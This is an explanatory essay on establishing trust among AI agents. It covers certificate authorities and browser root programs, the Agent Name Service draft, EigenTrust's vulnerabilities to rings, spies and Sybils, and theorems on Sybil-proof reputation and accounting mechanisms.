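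Helme points out that most programs that make secure connections outside a browser, including curl and the standard tools for Python, Java and Node, trust a list of root certificates stored on the computer. By default, they check neither Certificate Transparency logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. AI agents commonly use these tools to connect to each other. An agent that checks certificates this way is only as secure as the least secure authority it trusts, and it lacks the protections that browsers have added since 2011.

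Less dramatic errors are common. The Hacker News reported that in July 2024 DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business, announced that it would revoke more than 83,000 certificates within 24 hours because of a mistake in how it had checked that customers controlled their domains.

### Who can expel an authority

Certificate authorities have common rules and auditors, but the rules have force mainly because Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft decide which roots their software accepts. eMudhra announced on 22 October that it would leave the certificate business. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) describes the company as one of the few Indian root authorities that major browsers trusted.

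By the time of eMudhra's exit, Google had already decided to remove one of the company's roots. Google also asked how eMudhra had handled its other keys, and the answers did not satisfy the Chrome Root Program. *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would reject new certificates under the remaining root too. Certificates with a log timestamp from 16 November 2026 or earlier would continue to work. Because the cut-off uses the log's timestamp, the authority cannot get around the rule by backdating a certificate.

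Browser makers can also change the rules for everyone. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting any authority that uses a certain common type of key from 15 March 2027. The change is part of the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that haven't replaced the affected certificates by then.

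A score could not do what removal from the browsers' list of trusted authorities does. Suppose browsers had rated authorities from 0 to 1 and lowered DigiNotar's rating from 0.99 to 0.6 after the attack. The browser would still have had to decide whether to open the connection, and if it did, the false Google certificate would have been just as dangerous. Ratings also give an authority little reason to be careful, because the people at risk are not its customers. A site owner who moves to a better authority gains almost no protection while browsers still accept the worse one. Removal protects everybody at once and takes away the authority's business.

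A browser vendor can limit the domains for which it trusts an authority instead of expelling the authority altogether. In 2014, after false certificates appeared under an Indian government root, Google planned to accept that root only for seven named domains, including gov.in and the Reserve Bank of India's. Such a limit reduces the damage an authority can do, and setting it doesn't require measuring how trustworthy the authority is.

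A few companies hold a great deal of power over certificate authorities, which is an obvious objection to this system. Google runs an authority of its own, so it makes rules for its competitors. Zimmermann wanted to spare PGP's users this kind of arrangement. But these companies were able to remove DigiNotar in days, while no one could make the operators of the PGP keyservers adopt a repair.

Expulsion also works because an expelled authority cannot easily start again under a new name. It would first need audits and the approval of several browser makers. An expelled AI agent may need only a new domain, which costs a few dollars.

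### Certificates for AI agents

Several groups now want to give AI agents certificates. One of the most developed proposals is the *Agent Name Service*, described in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards. The service ties every agent to a domain name. A *registration authority* checks that the applicant controls the domain, and the agent then gets two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain. The other comes from a private certificate authority and covers both the domain and the version number of the agent's software. Any change to the software requires a new version number and a new registration. The registration authority records each registration, update and revocation in an append-only log like those of Certificate Transparency.

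Sine (2026) argues for the service in a Fortune article, *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard and employs one of the draft's authors. The Linux Foundation now hosts the project. GoDaddy calls itself the world's largest seller of domain names, so it would gain from a system in which every agent needs one. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* already advertises an agent registry built on the service.

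Sine writes that the service lets a business verify who operates an agent and whether its software matches the registered version. The draft supports a weaker claim. The minimum registration shows only that somebody controls a domain, and the draft points out that a fraudster could meet this requirement by registering a name resembling a well-known supplier's. An identifier for the legal entity behind the agent is optional. The log proves which software version the operator *declared*, and when. A monitoring service compares the agent's published description and domain records with the log, but this does not reveal which model produces the answers, so an operator who swapped the model without registering the change would keep a valid certificate.

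Sine also worries that a supplier could buy a purchasing agent that its customers use, keep the name and software, and nudge it to recommend the supplier's products. The draft requires the registration authority to revoke the old registration if the domain passes to a new owner. But if the supplier buys the whole company that owns the domain, the records might not change.

The draft allows any organisation to run a registration authority. Software would eventually download a bundle of root certificates for all the "compliant" ones, so somebody would have to decide which authorities are compliant and remove the rest, as browser makers do with their own long lists of authorities.

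Like a signature on a PGP key, a certificate would let agent A confirm that an offer came from D. The optional identifier could also let A find out which company to pursue if D's work is bad. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) considers liability perhaps the best reason to identify agents. She also warns that the same identifiers could let services connect a person's activities across many agents and learn far more than any one transaction requires.

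The certificate would contain no evidence about D's conduct. Courtney and colleagues say that the registration authority answers only "Who are you?", and they leave conduct to separate auditors and reputation scores. On the web, too, a shop that never delivers its goods can hold a valid certificate, and the authority that issued it has done nothing wrong. Browser makers expel authorities for issuing certificates that name the wrong party, which an outsider can often prove from the certificate and the logs. To expel an agent for bad work, someone would first have to establish that the work was bad.

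## EigenTrust: one global score from everybody's ratings

Certificates don't show whether the party behind a name does good work. Users of the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s had to judge this without reliable names. They downloaded files directly from each other's computers, called *peers*, and anyone could join anonymously. On networks such as Gnutella, malicious peers answered almost any request with fake or broken files. A peer could make any number of these files, so *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring peers rather than files.

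EigenTrust gives every peer one global score, which is high if high-scoring peers have received good files from it. It is modeled on PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if highly ranked pages link to it. Some recent proposals apply the same idea to AI agents, including the ranking in *Internet 3.0* (2025).

### From ratings to scores

After each download, a peer records whether the file was good. Peer *i*'s local rating of peer *j*, written *s*ᵢⱼ, is the number of good files it has had from *j* minus the number of bad ones. EigenTrust turns these ratings into shares:

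*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0)

EigenTrust sets negative ratings to zero, then scales each peer's ratings so that they add up to 1. A cheating peer therefore can't gain influence by giving its friends enormous ratings.

If peer *i* has never used peer *k*, it can ask the peers it has used, and weight each answer by its trust in whoever gives it:

*t*ᵢₖ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *c*ⱼₖ

Repeating this step adds the opinions of friends of friends, then of their friends, and so on. After enough rounds, everyone arrives at the same list of scores, so the whole network can use one list. The list is an eigenvector of the table of shares, which is where the algorithm gets its name.

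This works only if trust can't get stuck in one corner of the network. Kamvar and colleagues therefore pick a few *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's designers, and return part of the trust to them in every round:

*t*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *a* *p*

Here *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of scores after round *k*, and *C* is the table of all the shares. Multiplying by *C*ᵀ, which is *C* with its rows and columns swapped, distributes each peer's current score according to its shares. The list *p* divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers and gives everyone else zero, and *a* is the fraction of trust that returns to the pre-trusted peers. The computation also starts from *p*. A peer with no positive ratings to give counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers.

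Suppose a network has four users, and only Ada is pre-trusted. Ada has received seven good files and one bad one from Ben, two good ones from Cal, and three bad ones from Dan. Her ratings are 6, 2 and −3, so her shares are 0.75 for Ben, 0.25 for Cal and 0 for Dan. Ben divides his trust equally between Ada and Cal. Cal gives half to Ada, a quarter to Ben and a quarter to Dan, who has sent him a few real files. Dan gives everything to Ada. The EigenTrust paper doesn't set a value for *a*, but *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) gives 0.15 as a typical value for PageRank.

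| Round | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Settled | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

In round 2, for example, Ben receives 0.75 of Ada's 0.15 and 0.25 of Cal's 0.21. That adds up to about 0.17, and 85% of that is 0.14. The scores swing back and forth at first and settle by about the tenth round. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulated network of 1,000 peers, they settled in fewer than ten rounds.

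A random walk gives the same scores. The walker starts at Ada and moves from peer to peer, choosing each next peer with probabilities given by the current peer's shares. At every step there is a 15% chance that the walker returns to Ada instead. In the long run, the walker spends 42% of the time at Ada, 31% at Ben, 22% at Cal and 5% at Dan. A peer can raise its score only by getting the walker to visit more often or stay longer.

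### What the scores leave out

Turning ratings into shares discards a good deal of information. Ada got three bad files from Dan, but her share for him is zero, the same as if she had never dealt with him. The paper acknowledges this.

It also acknowledges that the shares have no absolute meaning. If Ben gives two peers equal shares, both may be excellent or both mediocre. The final scores have the same defect, because they always add up to 1 and so shrink as the network grows. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) notes that most systems of this type produce only a ranking. A ranking is enough for choosing among several peers that offer the same song, but a buyer with a single offer can't tell from a score of 0.05 whether the seller is good enough.

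Subtracting bad files from good ones also means that busy peers can outscore careful ones. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *EigenTrust++*, point out that a peer with 20 good files and no bad ones gets the same local rating as one with 10,000 good and 9,980 bad. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, found in simulated markets that an honest trader's score grew roughly in line with the number of trades, so picking the highest score tended to select experience rather than honesty.

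Another problem is that an AI agent's operator can change the model behind its name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) observes that EigenTrust assumes fairly stable identities and does not deal directly with agents whose code has been replaced.

### Closed rings

A group of peers can keep the random walker from leaving by rating only each other. Let *f* be the trust that outsiders' ratings direct at the group in each round, and *R* the group's total score. In each round the group keeps a fraction 1 − *a* of what it already had and of what comes in. Its total settles where *R* = (1 − *a*)(*f* + *R*), which gives

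*R* = (1 − *a*) *f* / *a*

A single peer that passed its trust on to outsiders would hold only (1 − *a*) *f*. Closing the ring therefore multiplies the trust by 1/*a*, or 6.7 when *a* is 0.15.

Dan can do this with one Sybil. He creates an identity called Eve, gives Eve all his trust, and has Eve give it all back. Together, Dan and Eve end up with 24.8% of the trust in the network, up from the 4.7% Dan had alone. The increase is 5.3-fold rather than 6.7-fold because the ring reduces everyone else's trust, including that of Cal, whose rating gives the ring trust. Dan's own score rises to 13.4%, slightly less than three times what it was. Hopcroft and Sheldon say that this trick can often multiply a web page's PageRank by three to four.

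The formula for the ring's total does not include the number of Sybils, so adding more would not increase it. More Sybils can still help an attacker who has also rated honest peers, because the attacker's ratings of Sybils leave a smaller share for everyone else. In Traupman's market, one Sybil measurably raised an attacker's score, and with 50 Sybils the score more than doubled.

Hopcroft and Sheldon propose a good repair for rings, which scores each peer by the chance that the walker reaches it before the next return to the start. Only the first visit counts, so a peer gains nothing by sending the walker round in circles. Dan's chance is about 25%, with or without Eve. Traupman's RAW algorithm instead forbids the walker from visiting any peer twice between returns. Both repairs need more computation than EigenTrust.

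### Why the starting trust must not go to everyone

How much Sybils can gain depends on *p*. PageRank originally divided *p* equally among all web pages. If EigenTrust divided *p* equally among all peers, Sybils could pool their base amounts, as they could under *The Trust Fabric*.

Suppose 100 honest peers rate only each other, and an attacker adds 900 Sybils that also rate only each other. No trust passes between the two groups, so each ends up with its share of *p*, and the Sybils hold 90% of all the trust. If the other Sybils rate one main identity and it rates them in return, that identity can hold about 41%, compared with 0.1% for an average honest peer. With 9,900 Sybils, the attacker would hold 99% without having to send anyone a file.

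*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (2018) proves that every ranking that ignores who is trusted has this weakness. An attacker can copy every peer and link in the network with no effort. Nothing in the structure distinguishes the copy from the original, so the copy can get half of the total score.

If *p* contains only trusted peers, a Sybil has no trust until a peer with trust rates it. The group's total is again (1 − *a*) *f* / *a*, however many Sybils it contains. Farach-Colton and colleagues similarly prove that an attacker who takes over a peer with score *x* can raise the combined score of all its identities to at most about *x*/*a*. To gain more, the attacker must win over or hack other peers that already have trust. This is a real defence, but a ring still gains something, and proofs show that no global score of this kind can be completely Sybil-proof.

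### The simulations

A file-sharing network has no central server to compute scores, and a peer that computed its own could lie about it. EigenTrust has several other peers, called *score managers*, compute each peer's score. A hash function converts the peer's identifier into positions in a shared address space, and the peers that cover those positions become its managers. Newcomers can't choose which positions they cover, so a dishonest peer can't make itself the manager of its own score. Anyone who wants a peer's score asks all its managers and accepts the majority's answer.

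Kamvar and colleagues tested the system on small simulated networks, typically with about 60 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. Good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. Malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers to receive as many requests as possible. When several peers offered a file, the downloader usually chose among them at random, with chances in proportion to their scores, because always choosing the top scorer would have overloaded that peer. In 10% of cases, the downloader instead picked a peer with a score of zero, to give newcomers a start. For comparison, the researchers also simulated the same networks with purely random choices.

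The simplest attackers were *lone cheats*, which always sent bad files and gave good ratings to other cheats they met. With EigenTrust, about 10% of downloads were bad. Then the cheats formed a *ring* and rated only each other. When they made up 40% of the network, 87% of downloads were bad with random choice, compared with about 10% with EigenTrust.

*Camouflage* was more effective. In a network of 73 peers, 20 cheats formed a ring but sometimes sent real files to earn good ratings from outsiders. They did the most harm when half the files they sent were real, at which point 28% of all downloads were bad.

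In the fourth attack, the malicious peers split into two groups. *Spies* sent only real files, earned good ratings, and gave all their trust to partners that sent only bad files. With 500 real uploads, the attackers caused about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of real uploads under camouflage. The comparison is not quite fair, because the spy experiment had 40 malicious peers instead of 20.

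Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007), in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, repeated the attacks with equal proportions of malicious peers, in networks with 100 good peers and five pre-trusted ones. Their results under EigenTrust leave little doubt about which attack is worst:

| Malicious peers | Lone cheats | Ring | Camouflage | Spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% bad downloads | 4% | 4% | 10% |
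| 25% | 7% | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 10% | 22% | 56% |
| 70% | 14% | 15.5% | 25% | 60% |

### The claim about 70%

Kamvar and colleagues write that EigenTrust is highly effective even when up to 70% of peers form a malicious collective. Their simulations support a narrower claim, because the malicious peers in the collective never sent a good file, so honest peers had no reason to rate them above zero. In the formula, *f* was close to zero, so multiplying it by 6.7 made little difference. Fan and colleagues, who reproduced the results, give the same explanation. Traupman calls the claim of resistance to collusion false, because every member of a colluding group gained in his market. The two results are compatible, since his attackers already had some reputation to multiply.

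The simulations also assumed that the score managers reported every score correctly. The authors concede that a collective with more than 40% of the peers could influence majority votes. If each peer has three managers, chosen at random, colluders who make up 40% of the network will control at least two of them for about 35% of peers. If colluders make up 70%, they will do so for 78% of peers. The authors thought such a large collective unlikely unless someone had created it from Sybils, but an attacker would create one that way.

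The paper describes two more attacks but doesn't simulate them. In one, an attacker creates thousands of identities and discards each after it has sent one bad file. This exploits the 10% of choices reserved for newcomers and crowds out honest newcomers. The paper suggests requiring some effort to join, such as reading distorted text from an image. That was a reasonable obstacle in 2003, but AI agents can now read such text easily.

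In the other attack, a peer sends a virus on every hundredth request and the real file on the other 99. Its local ratings stay strongly positive because every file counts the same, however much harm it does. The EigenTrust paper acknowledges that the algorithm does not address this attack, and treats it as tolerable on networks where people mostly exchanged music and other media. It would be far less tolerable among agents that handle payments.

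### Spies and laundering

The spy attack is the closest of these to reputation laundering, because the spies' partners benefit from a good record that only the spies earned. If Dan sent only real files and gave all his trust to Eve, Eve would receive 85% of Dan's score in every round, even if Ada, Ben and Cal had received only bad files from Eve. Their bad ratings would have no effect because EigenTrust turns them into zeros. Dan would lose nothing, since his files are good and nobody checks whom he recommends.

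EigenTrust is vulnerable because it uses one score for both a peer's conduct and its judgement of others. Kamvar and colleagues assume that peers who are honest about their files are also likely to be honest in their ratings. Fan and colleagues found that EigenTrust did worse than choosing peers at random when 40% of good peers' ratings were dishonest and 10% to 30% of peers were malicious.

Donato and colleagues try to catch spies by bringing back the negative ratings. They give each peer a *badness* score, which is the sum of the bad ratings it has received, weighted by the raters' EigenTrust scores. A peer's *dishonesty* is the total badness of the peers it has recommended. Spies have high dishonesty but no badness. With both scores in use, the share of bad downloads under the spy attack fell to 2% or 3% at every proportion of malicious peers they tried, including 70%.

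Counting negative ratings lets a group slander honest peers, and spies with high scores are well placed to do so. Donato and colleagues leave this problem for later work, though their solution would be nearly complete if negative ratings were always sincere. Their method also penalises some good peers by mistake, but careful tuning kept this below 3%.

EigenTrust++, the repair by Fan and colleagues, has each peer give more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble its own. It reduced bad downloads under both camouflage and spying. But a spy can gain this weight by rating almost everyone truthfully. Suppose Ada and a spy have both rated the same 100 peers as either +1 or −1 and disagree only about the spy's partner. The spy's false rating of its partner is the only one the attacker needs, and by the paper's formula the similarity between Ada and the spy is still 1 − √(2²/100) = 0.8, where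 1 is perfect agreement.

### When a pre-trusted peer cheats

EigenTrust's defence against rings and Sybils depends on the pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues call them essential and admit that a pre-trusted peer in a malicious collective "would compromise the quality of the algorithm". They suggest choosing very few, perhaps the network's designers, and leave to others a thorough study of how to choose them.

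Suppose one of three pre-trusted peers joins a closed ring. In each round, that peer receives *a*/3 from *p*, whatever it has done, and the ring keeps a fraction 1 − *a* of its existing trust. Even if no honest peer rates any member, the ring's total trust *R* settles where *R* = (1 − *a*) *R* + *a*/3, so *R* = 1/3. That one peer gives the ring a third of all the trust in the network, for any value of *a*. With 30 pre-trusted peers, one corrupt peer would give the ring about 3%, but somebody would have to vet all 30 and keep watching them. The advice to choose very few pre-trusted peers makes a bad choice less likely but more harmful.

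A pre-trusted peer can also profit by cheating through Sybils. In Traupman's simulations, Sybils created by pre-trusted attackers scored nine times as high, on average, as those created by other attackers. Creating them lowered a pre-trusted attacker's own score by only about 5%. The attacker could then use the Sybils for fraud and discard them.

Farach-Colton and colleagues propose computing a separate set of scores from each of several seeds, giving every participant the lowest of its scores, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This corrects a bias in favour of participants close to any one seed and keeps most of the protection against Sybils. But it assumes that no attacker can take over a seed. A dishonest seed could reduce honest participants' final scores to zero by sending them no trust, because their lowest score would then be zero.

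Traupman would let users choose their own seeds from a large pool, leaving out the peer they want to judge and its immediate neighbours. A corrupt seed would then affect only the users who picked it, and attackers could not know in advance whom to corrupt. The system would have to store a separate set of scores for every possible seed and combine them for each query. It would also produce personalised scores instead of one global score.

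## What has been proved about fake identities

A proof can cover every algorithm that meets certain conditions, including those nobody has designed yet, whereas simulations can only test known attacks on existing algorithms. Most of the several proofs about Sybils are discouraging, but they rest on premises that a designer can sometimes change.

### Why vouching doesn't establish identity

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on an open network could tell whether two strangers were really two parties. His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and the cryptography works. But a participant sees the others only as identities, such as public keys. It can learn whether two identities belong to different parties from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from identities it has already accepted. Douceur removes the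 authority and examines what the other two can achieve.

To test strangers directly, the tester has to give them a task that one party could not do alone. The tester might send each of them a different computational puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that participant needs a minute, an attacker with a hundred times the computing power can solve a hundred puzzles in the same minute and pass as a hundred parties. The tester also has to test everyone at once, because otherwise an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and collect identities without limit.

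Vouching makes this worse. Suppose participants accept any newcomer that three accepted identities vouch for. An attacker with three times the minimum computing power can get three identities through the direct test, then use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Requiring ten identities to vouch instead of three means the attacker needs more computing power to start, but every later identity still takes no additional computing power.

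Even the weakest possible attacker can gain many fake identities if honest vouchers don't coordinate their tests. Suppose 300 honest participants test newcomers with puzzles, each at a different time. The attacker solves the puzzles of three participants under one name, the next three under another, and so on. It ends up with 100 identities, each with three honest vouchers.

To prevent fake identities without an authority, everyone would need nearly the same resources, everyone would have to test all newcomers simultaneously, and the number of participants required to vouch for a newcomer would have to exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

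The authority can be implicit. Systems that identify computers by their internet addresses rely on whoever allocates the addresses, and PGP users who compared passports relied on the governments that issued them. An authority must also ensure that nobody gets two identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check.

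Douceur's result is about how many identities an attacker can create. It doesn't settle whether a score could make the extra ones useless, as GnuPG's classic rule does by ignoring signatures from anyone the user hasn't chosen to trust.

### Copying the graph

A *reputation function* takes a trust graph and gives each participant a score. It is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the participants are. It is *rank-Sybilproof* if no participant can use Sybils to match or overtake someone who previously ranked higher.

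Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function is rank-Sybilproof, apart from the useless one that gives everybody the same score. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, sketches the proof, which goes as follows for an attacker X:

1. X creates a Sybil copy of every other participant and copies all the ratings among them.
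2. X joins the copy to the original at its own position. The copies rate X exactly as the originals do, and X rates each copy as it rates the original.
3. Swapping every original with its copy now leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function gives both members of each pair the same score.
4. Let W be anyone who used to outrank X. If W still does, W's copy has the same score as W, and X controls the copy. If W no longer does, X has caught up by itself. Either way, X now has an identity that ranks at least as high as W.

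The attack doesn't require anyone to rate a Sybil. In the network of Ada, Ben, Cal and Dan, suppose EigenTrust divided its starting trust equally among all users, which would make the algorithm symmetric. With *a* at 0.15, Ada would have the highest score, 0.35, and Dan the lowest, 0.09. If Dan copied the other three and joined the copy to himself, Ada and the false Ada would each score 0.18, and Dan's four identities would together hold 54% of the trust.

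*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem: no symmetric function is rank-Sybilproof, even if the attacker may add only one Sybil. Limiting each person to two accounts would therefore not make a symmetric function rank-Sybilproof.

The proof requires that swapping an agent with its copy leave the scores unchanged. Writers on the subject, including Tang, often use "symmetric" for the weaker condition that every observer sees the same score. If Ada is EigenTrust's only pre-trusted peer, everyone still sees the same scores, but swapping Ada with her copy would change them because the algorithm treats the real Ada differently. The theorem therefore doesn't cover EigenTrust with trust seeds. That version still fails, because closed rings multiply the trust they receive. A global score that measured everything from a fixed seed in a safer way could avoid the theorem's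 result, but everyone would then depend on whoever chose the seed.

### Scores that start from the observer

A personalised score uses the observer as the seed. An attacker can copy every participant, including the observer, but the copy of the observer has no special position because the observer knows which identity is its own.

This alone isn't enough, since the observer may still combine opinions badly. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores built from paths or flows are safe. In plain terms, no Sybil can score higher than its owner did alone if:

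- making a path longer never increases its value;
- dividing the trust on one path among several paths never increases the total;
- increasing the value of one path never lowers the combined score.

The sum rule in the translation example broke the second condition. When the attacker's agent S passed its trust through ten Sybils instead of one, D gained ten times as much.

Multiplying the trust scores along each path and taking the highest product satisfies all three conditions and is rank-Sybilproof. Suppose A ranks D above an attacker X. D's best path can't pass through X, because X would come earlier on that path and so score at least as high as D, which means X can't lower D's score. As long as honest participants haven't rated X's Sybils, every path to them passes through X, so none of them can score higher than X. PathRank, which ranks participants by their shortest path from the observer,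 is rank-Sybilproof for the same reason.

Other personalised scores are less resistant to Sybils. Some use *maximum flow*, the most trust that can pass from the observer to a participant when every link has a limited capacity. Loiseau notes that under such a score no Sybil can score higher than its owner did, but an attacker can still improve its rank. Suppose A's trust reaches D by two routes, 4 units directly and 3 through X, while X receives 5 units from A. D scores 7 and X scores 5. If X then moves its rating of D to a Sybil that nobody else trusts, D's score falls to 4 and X ranks higher with its 5.

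Using only the best path also ignores doubts from the other paths, as the translation example showed. Tang found that scores that better resist manipulation tend to use less of the available information.

An attacker can still gain a lot from Sybils under a rank-Sybilproof score, because the test applies to each identity separately. If X scores 0.72 and trusts a hundred Sybils completely, then without decay each Sybil also scores 0.72. This matters a great deal if each Sybil can take a deposit from a different customer and vanish, though it hardly matters to a website owner who wants one site to rank highly.

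### Ten units of work and any number of helpers

*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studies how much an attacker's identities can take in total. In its model, participants do work for each other, such as uploading files. All work is of equal quality, only the two parties involved see it, and nothing ties a payment or a report to the work. When several participants ask participant *i* for work, *i* serves the one with the highest score. A participant's score estimates how much work it has contributed minus how much it has consumed.

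They distinguish two strengths of transitive trust and two degrees of success for an attacker:

- Under *strong transitive trust*, once *j* has done enough work for *i*, it can vouch for any number of newcomers who have worked for *j*, and *i* will do a unit of work for each.
- Under *weak transitive trust*, *j* can be sure of getting only one newcomer served in this way.
- A Sybil attack is *strongly beneficial* if the work the attacker receives, divided by the work it does, can grow without limit.
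- It is *weakly beneficial* if the attacker or a Sybil gets work it would not otherwise have got, and the attacker's own score doesn't fall.

Suppose *j* does 10 units of work for *i*, then invents *n* helpers and reports that each has done 10 units for *j*. Each helper asks *i* for one unit and gets it. The attacker receives *n* units in return for 10, however many helpers it invents, so it breaks even with ten helpers and gains 990 units with a thousand.

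*Drop-Edge*, an earlier mechanism by the same researchers, shows how this can happen in a system that resists other kinds of lies. It scores a participant by the maximum flow of reported work from that participant to *i*, minus the maximum flow in the opposite direction. When *j* and *k* compete for *i*'s work, Drop-Edge ignores everything either has reported. Participants therefore can't raise their own scores or lower a rival's by making false reports, a property called *misreport-proofness*. But when a helper asks for work and *j* does not, *j*'s report about the helper counts. Each helper starts with a score of 10. The first drops to 9 after receiving its unit of work, but the second still has 10.

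Theorem 1 shows that a cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Every mechanism with strong transitive trust and misreport-proofness is open to strongly beneficial Sybil attacks, provided that it ignores names and that inactive accounts don't affect anybody's score. The proof replaces honest newcomers with false ones:

1. By strong transitive trust, there is a situation in which *j* works for *i*, *n* honest newcomers work for *j*, *j* reports this truthfully, and *i* serves all *n*.
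2. *i* did not see the newcomers work and knows about it only from *j*.
3. Replace the newcomers with *n* Sybils, and let *j* file the same reports about them. Only the names have changed, so the scores are the same and *i* serves all *n* Sybils.
4. Because the mechanism is misreport-proof, the false reports don't cost *j* anything. Its only cost is the work it did at the start, which doesn't depend on *n*.

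A weaker form of the theorem first appeared in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011). That version assumed only that one report could raise one newcomer's score, and it treated the attack as requiring no work. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues objected that *j* must first do work for *i*. With one Sybil, *j* might do 10 units of work to gain one. Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues repaired the result by adding the premise that vouching for another newcomer never lowers the scores of earlier ones. The 2014 theorem avoids the problem because strong transitive trust already covers any number of newcomers, and the proof counts *j*'s initial work.

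### Charging the voucher

The attack works because *j* can use the same 10 units of work to support every helper. Seuken and Parkes therefore modify Drop-Edge so that vouching uses up credit. In *Variant 1*, *i* keeps a balance for *j*, which rises by one for each unit of work *j* does for *i* and falls by one whenever *i* works for someone because of *j*'s reports. After ten helpers have drawn one unit each, the balance is zero, and *i* stops relying on *j*'s reports until *j* does more work for *i*.

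By Theorem 2, this mechanism provides weak transitive trust, remains misreport-proof and prevents strongly beneficial attacks. But *j* can still gain, because vouching uses up the balance without reducing *j*'s own score. After the helpers have drawn 10 units, *j* can draw up to 10 more for itself if nobody with a higher score is competing, for a total of up to 20 units in return for 10. By Theorem 3, every misreport-proof mechanism with even weak transitive trust is open to weakly beneficial attacks like this one, under the same conditions about names and inactive accounts.

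*Variant 2* removes the remaining gain by reducing *j*'s own score as well. When a helper draws a unit, *j* can draw one less, so *j* gains nothing by inventing helpers. But recommending an honest newcomer now also reduces what *j* can draw. The mechanism is therefore no longer misreport-proof, because *j* would do better to withhold the recommendation.

Transitive trust, misreport-proofness and complete protection against Sybils are therefore incompatible, but a designer can have any two of them:

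| Mechanism | Can *j* vouch for strangers? | Can *j* gain by misreporting? | What 10 units of work can buy with Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | Yes, any number | No | Any amount |
| Variant 1 | Until its credit runs out | No | Up to 20 units |
| Variant 2 | Until its credit runs out | Yes, by keeping quiet | 10 units |
| Same score for everyone | No | No | No better score |

Giving everyone the same score prevents anyone from raising their score with fake identities, but fake identities can still help them get chosen. If agent *i* chooses at random among agents with equal scores, someone who applies under a hundred names has a hundred chances of being picked.

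Variant 1 looks like the best choice for a practical system because it limits the attacker's gain to a small multiple of the work done and gives honest participants no reason to hide what they know. Stannat and colleagues reach a similar rule by a different approach. Under their rule, all the newcomers that *j* vouches for can together score no more than one of them would have scored alone, and the total along a chain of Sybils must also stay finite. They acknowledge that this gives some honest newcomers lower scores than they deserve.

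They also warn that limiting the total score is not always enough to protect *i*, because spending credit must also reduce what is left. Personalised PageRank scores, for example, never add up to more than 1, but an attacker can still obtain unlimited work by adding one Sybil and linking the two identities heavily to each other.

A perfectly safe system might never get started. If everyone begins with no reputation and nobody may take a risk, no one can do the first piece of work. Quinten Stokkink and colleagues prove a result of this kind for strictly sequential work and conclude that real systems have to relax the rules. One way to do this is to give some well-known identities credit at the start, which makes them trust seeds.

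### When the buyer can see the result

Seuken and Parkes assume that all work is equally good, so their attackers only take more than they give. A buyer of translations or code worries instead that the work will be bad. *Sybilproof transitive trust protocols* (Resnick and Sami, 2009) models such risky deals, in which the buyer sees afterwards whether the deal went well. Each party keeps a trust account for each other party. If A's balance for D covers what A could lose, A deals with D directly. Otherwise, A can go through a chain of parties whose balances cover the loss.

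Suppose A has a balance for B, and B has one for D, but A has none for D. A considers a job with a 60% chance of earning A $5 and a 40% chance of losing $4, for an average gain of $1.40. If the job fails, A deducts 4 from B's balance, because B made the deal possible, and B deducts 4 from D's. If B and D are the same person, that person has lost trust with A, so inventing D didn't help.

Success is harder to reward. A can add 5 to its balance for B, but B can't safely add anything to its balance for D on A's word, because A and D might be the same person faking a successful sale. Under this rule, the balances rise by 5 in total after a success and fall by 8 after a failure. The average change is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.2, so the deal reduces total trust even though it is profitable.

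Resnick and Sami prove that some waste is unavoidable when trust passes through intermediaries, though a better rule might reduce it. A can observe the outcome and identify a seller that cheats, but B can't tell from the outcome whether A and D are separate people.

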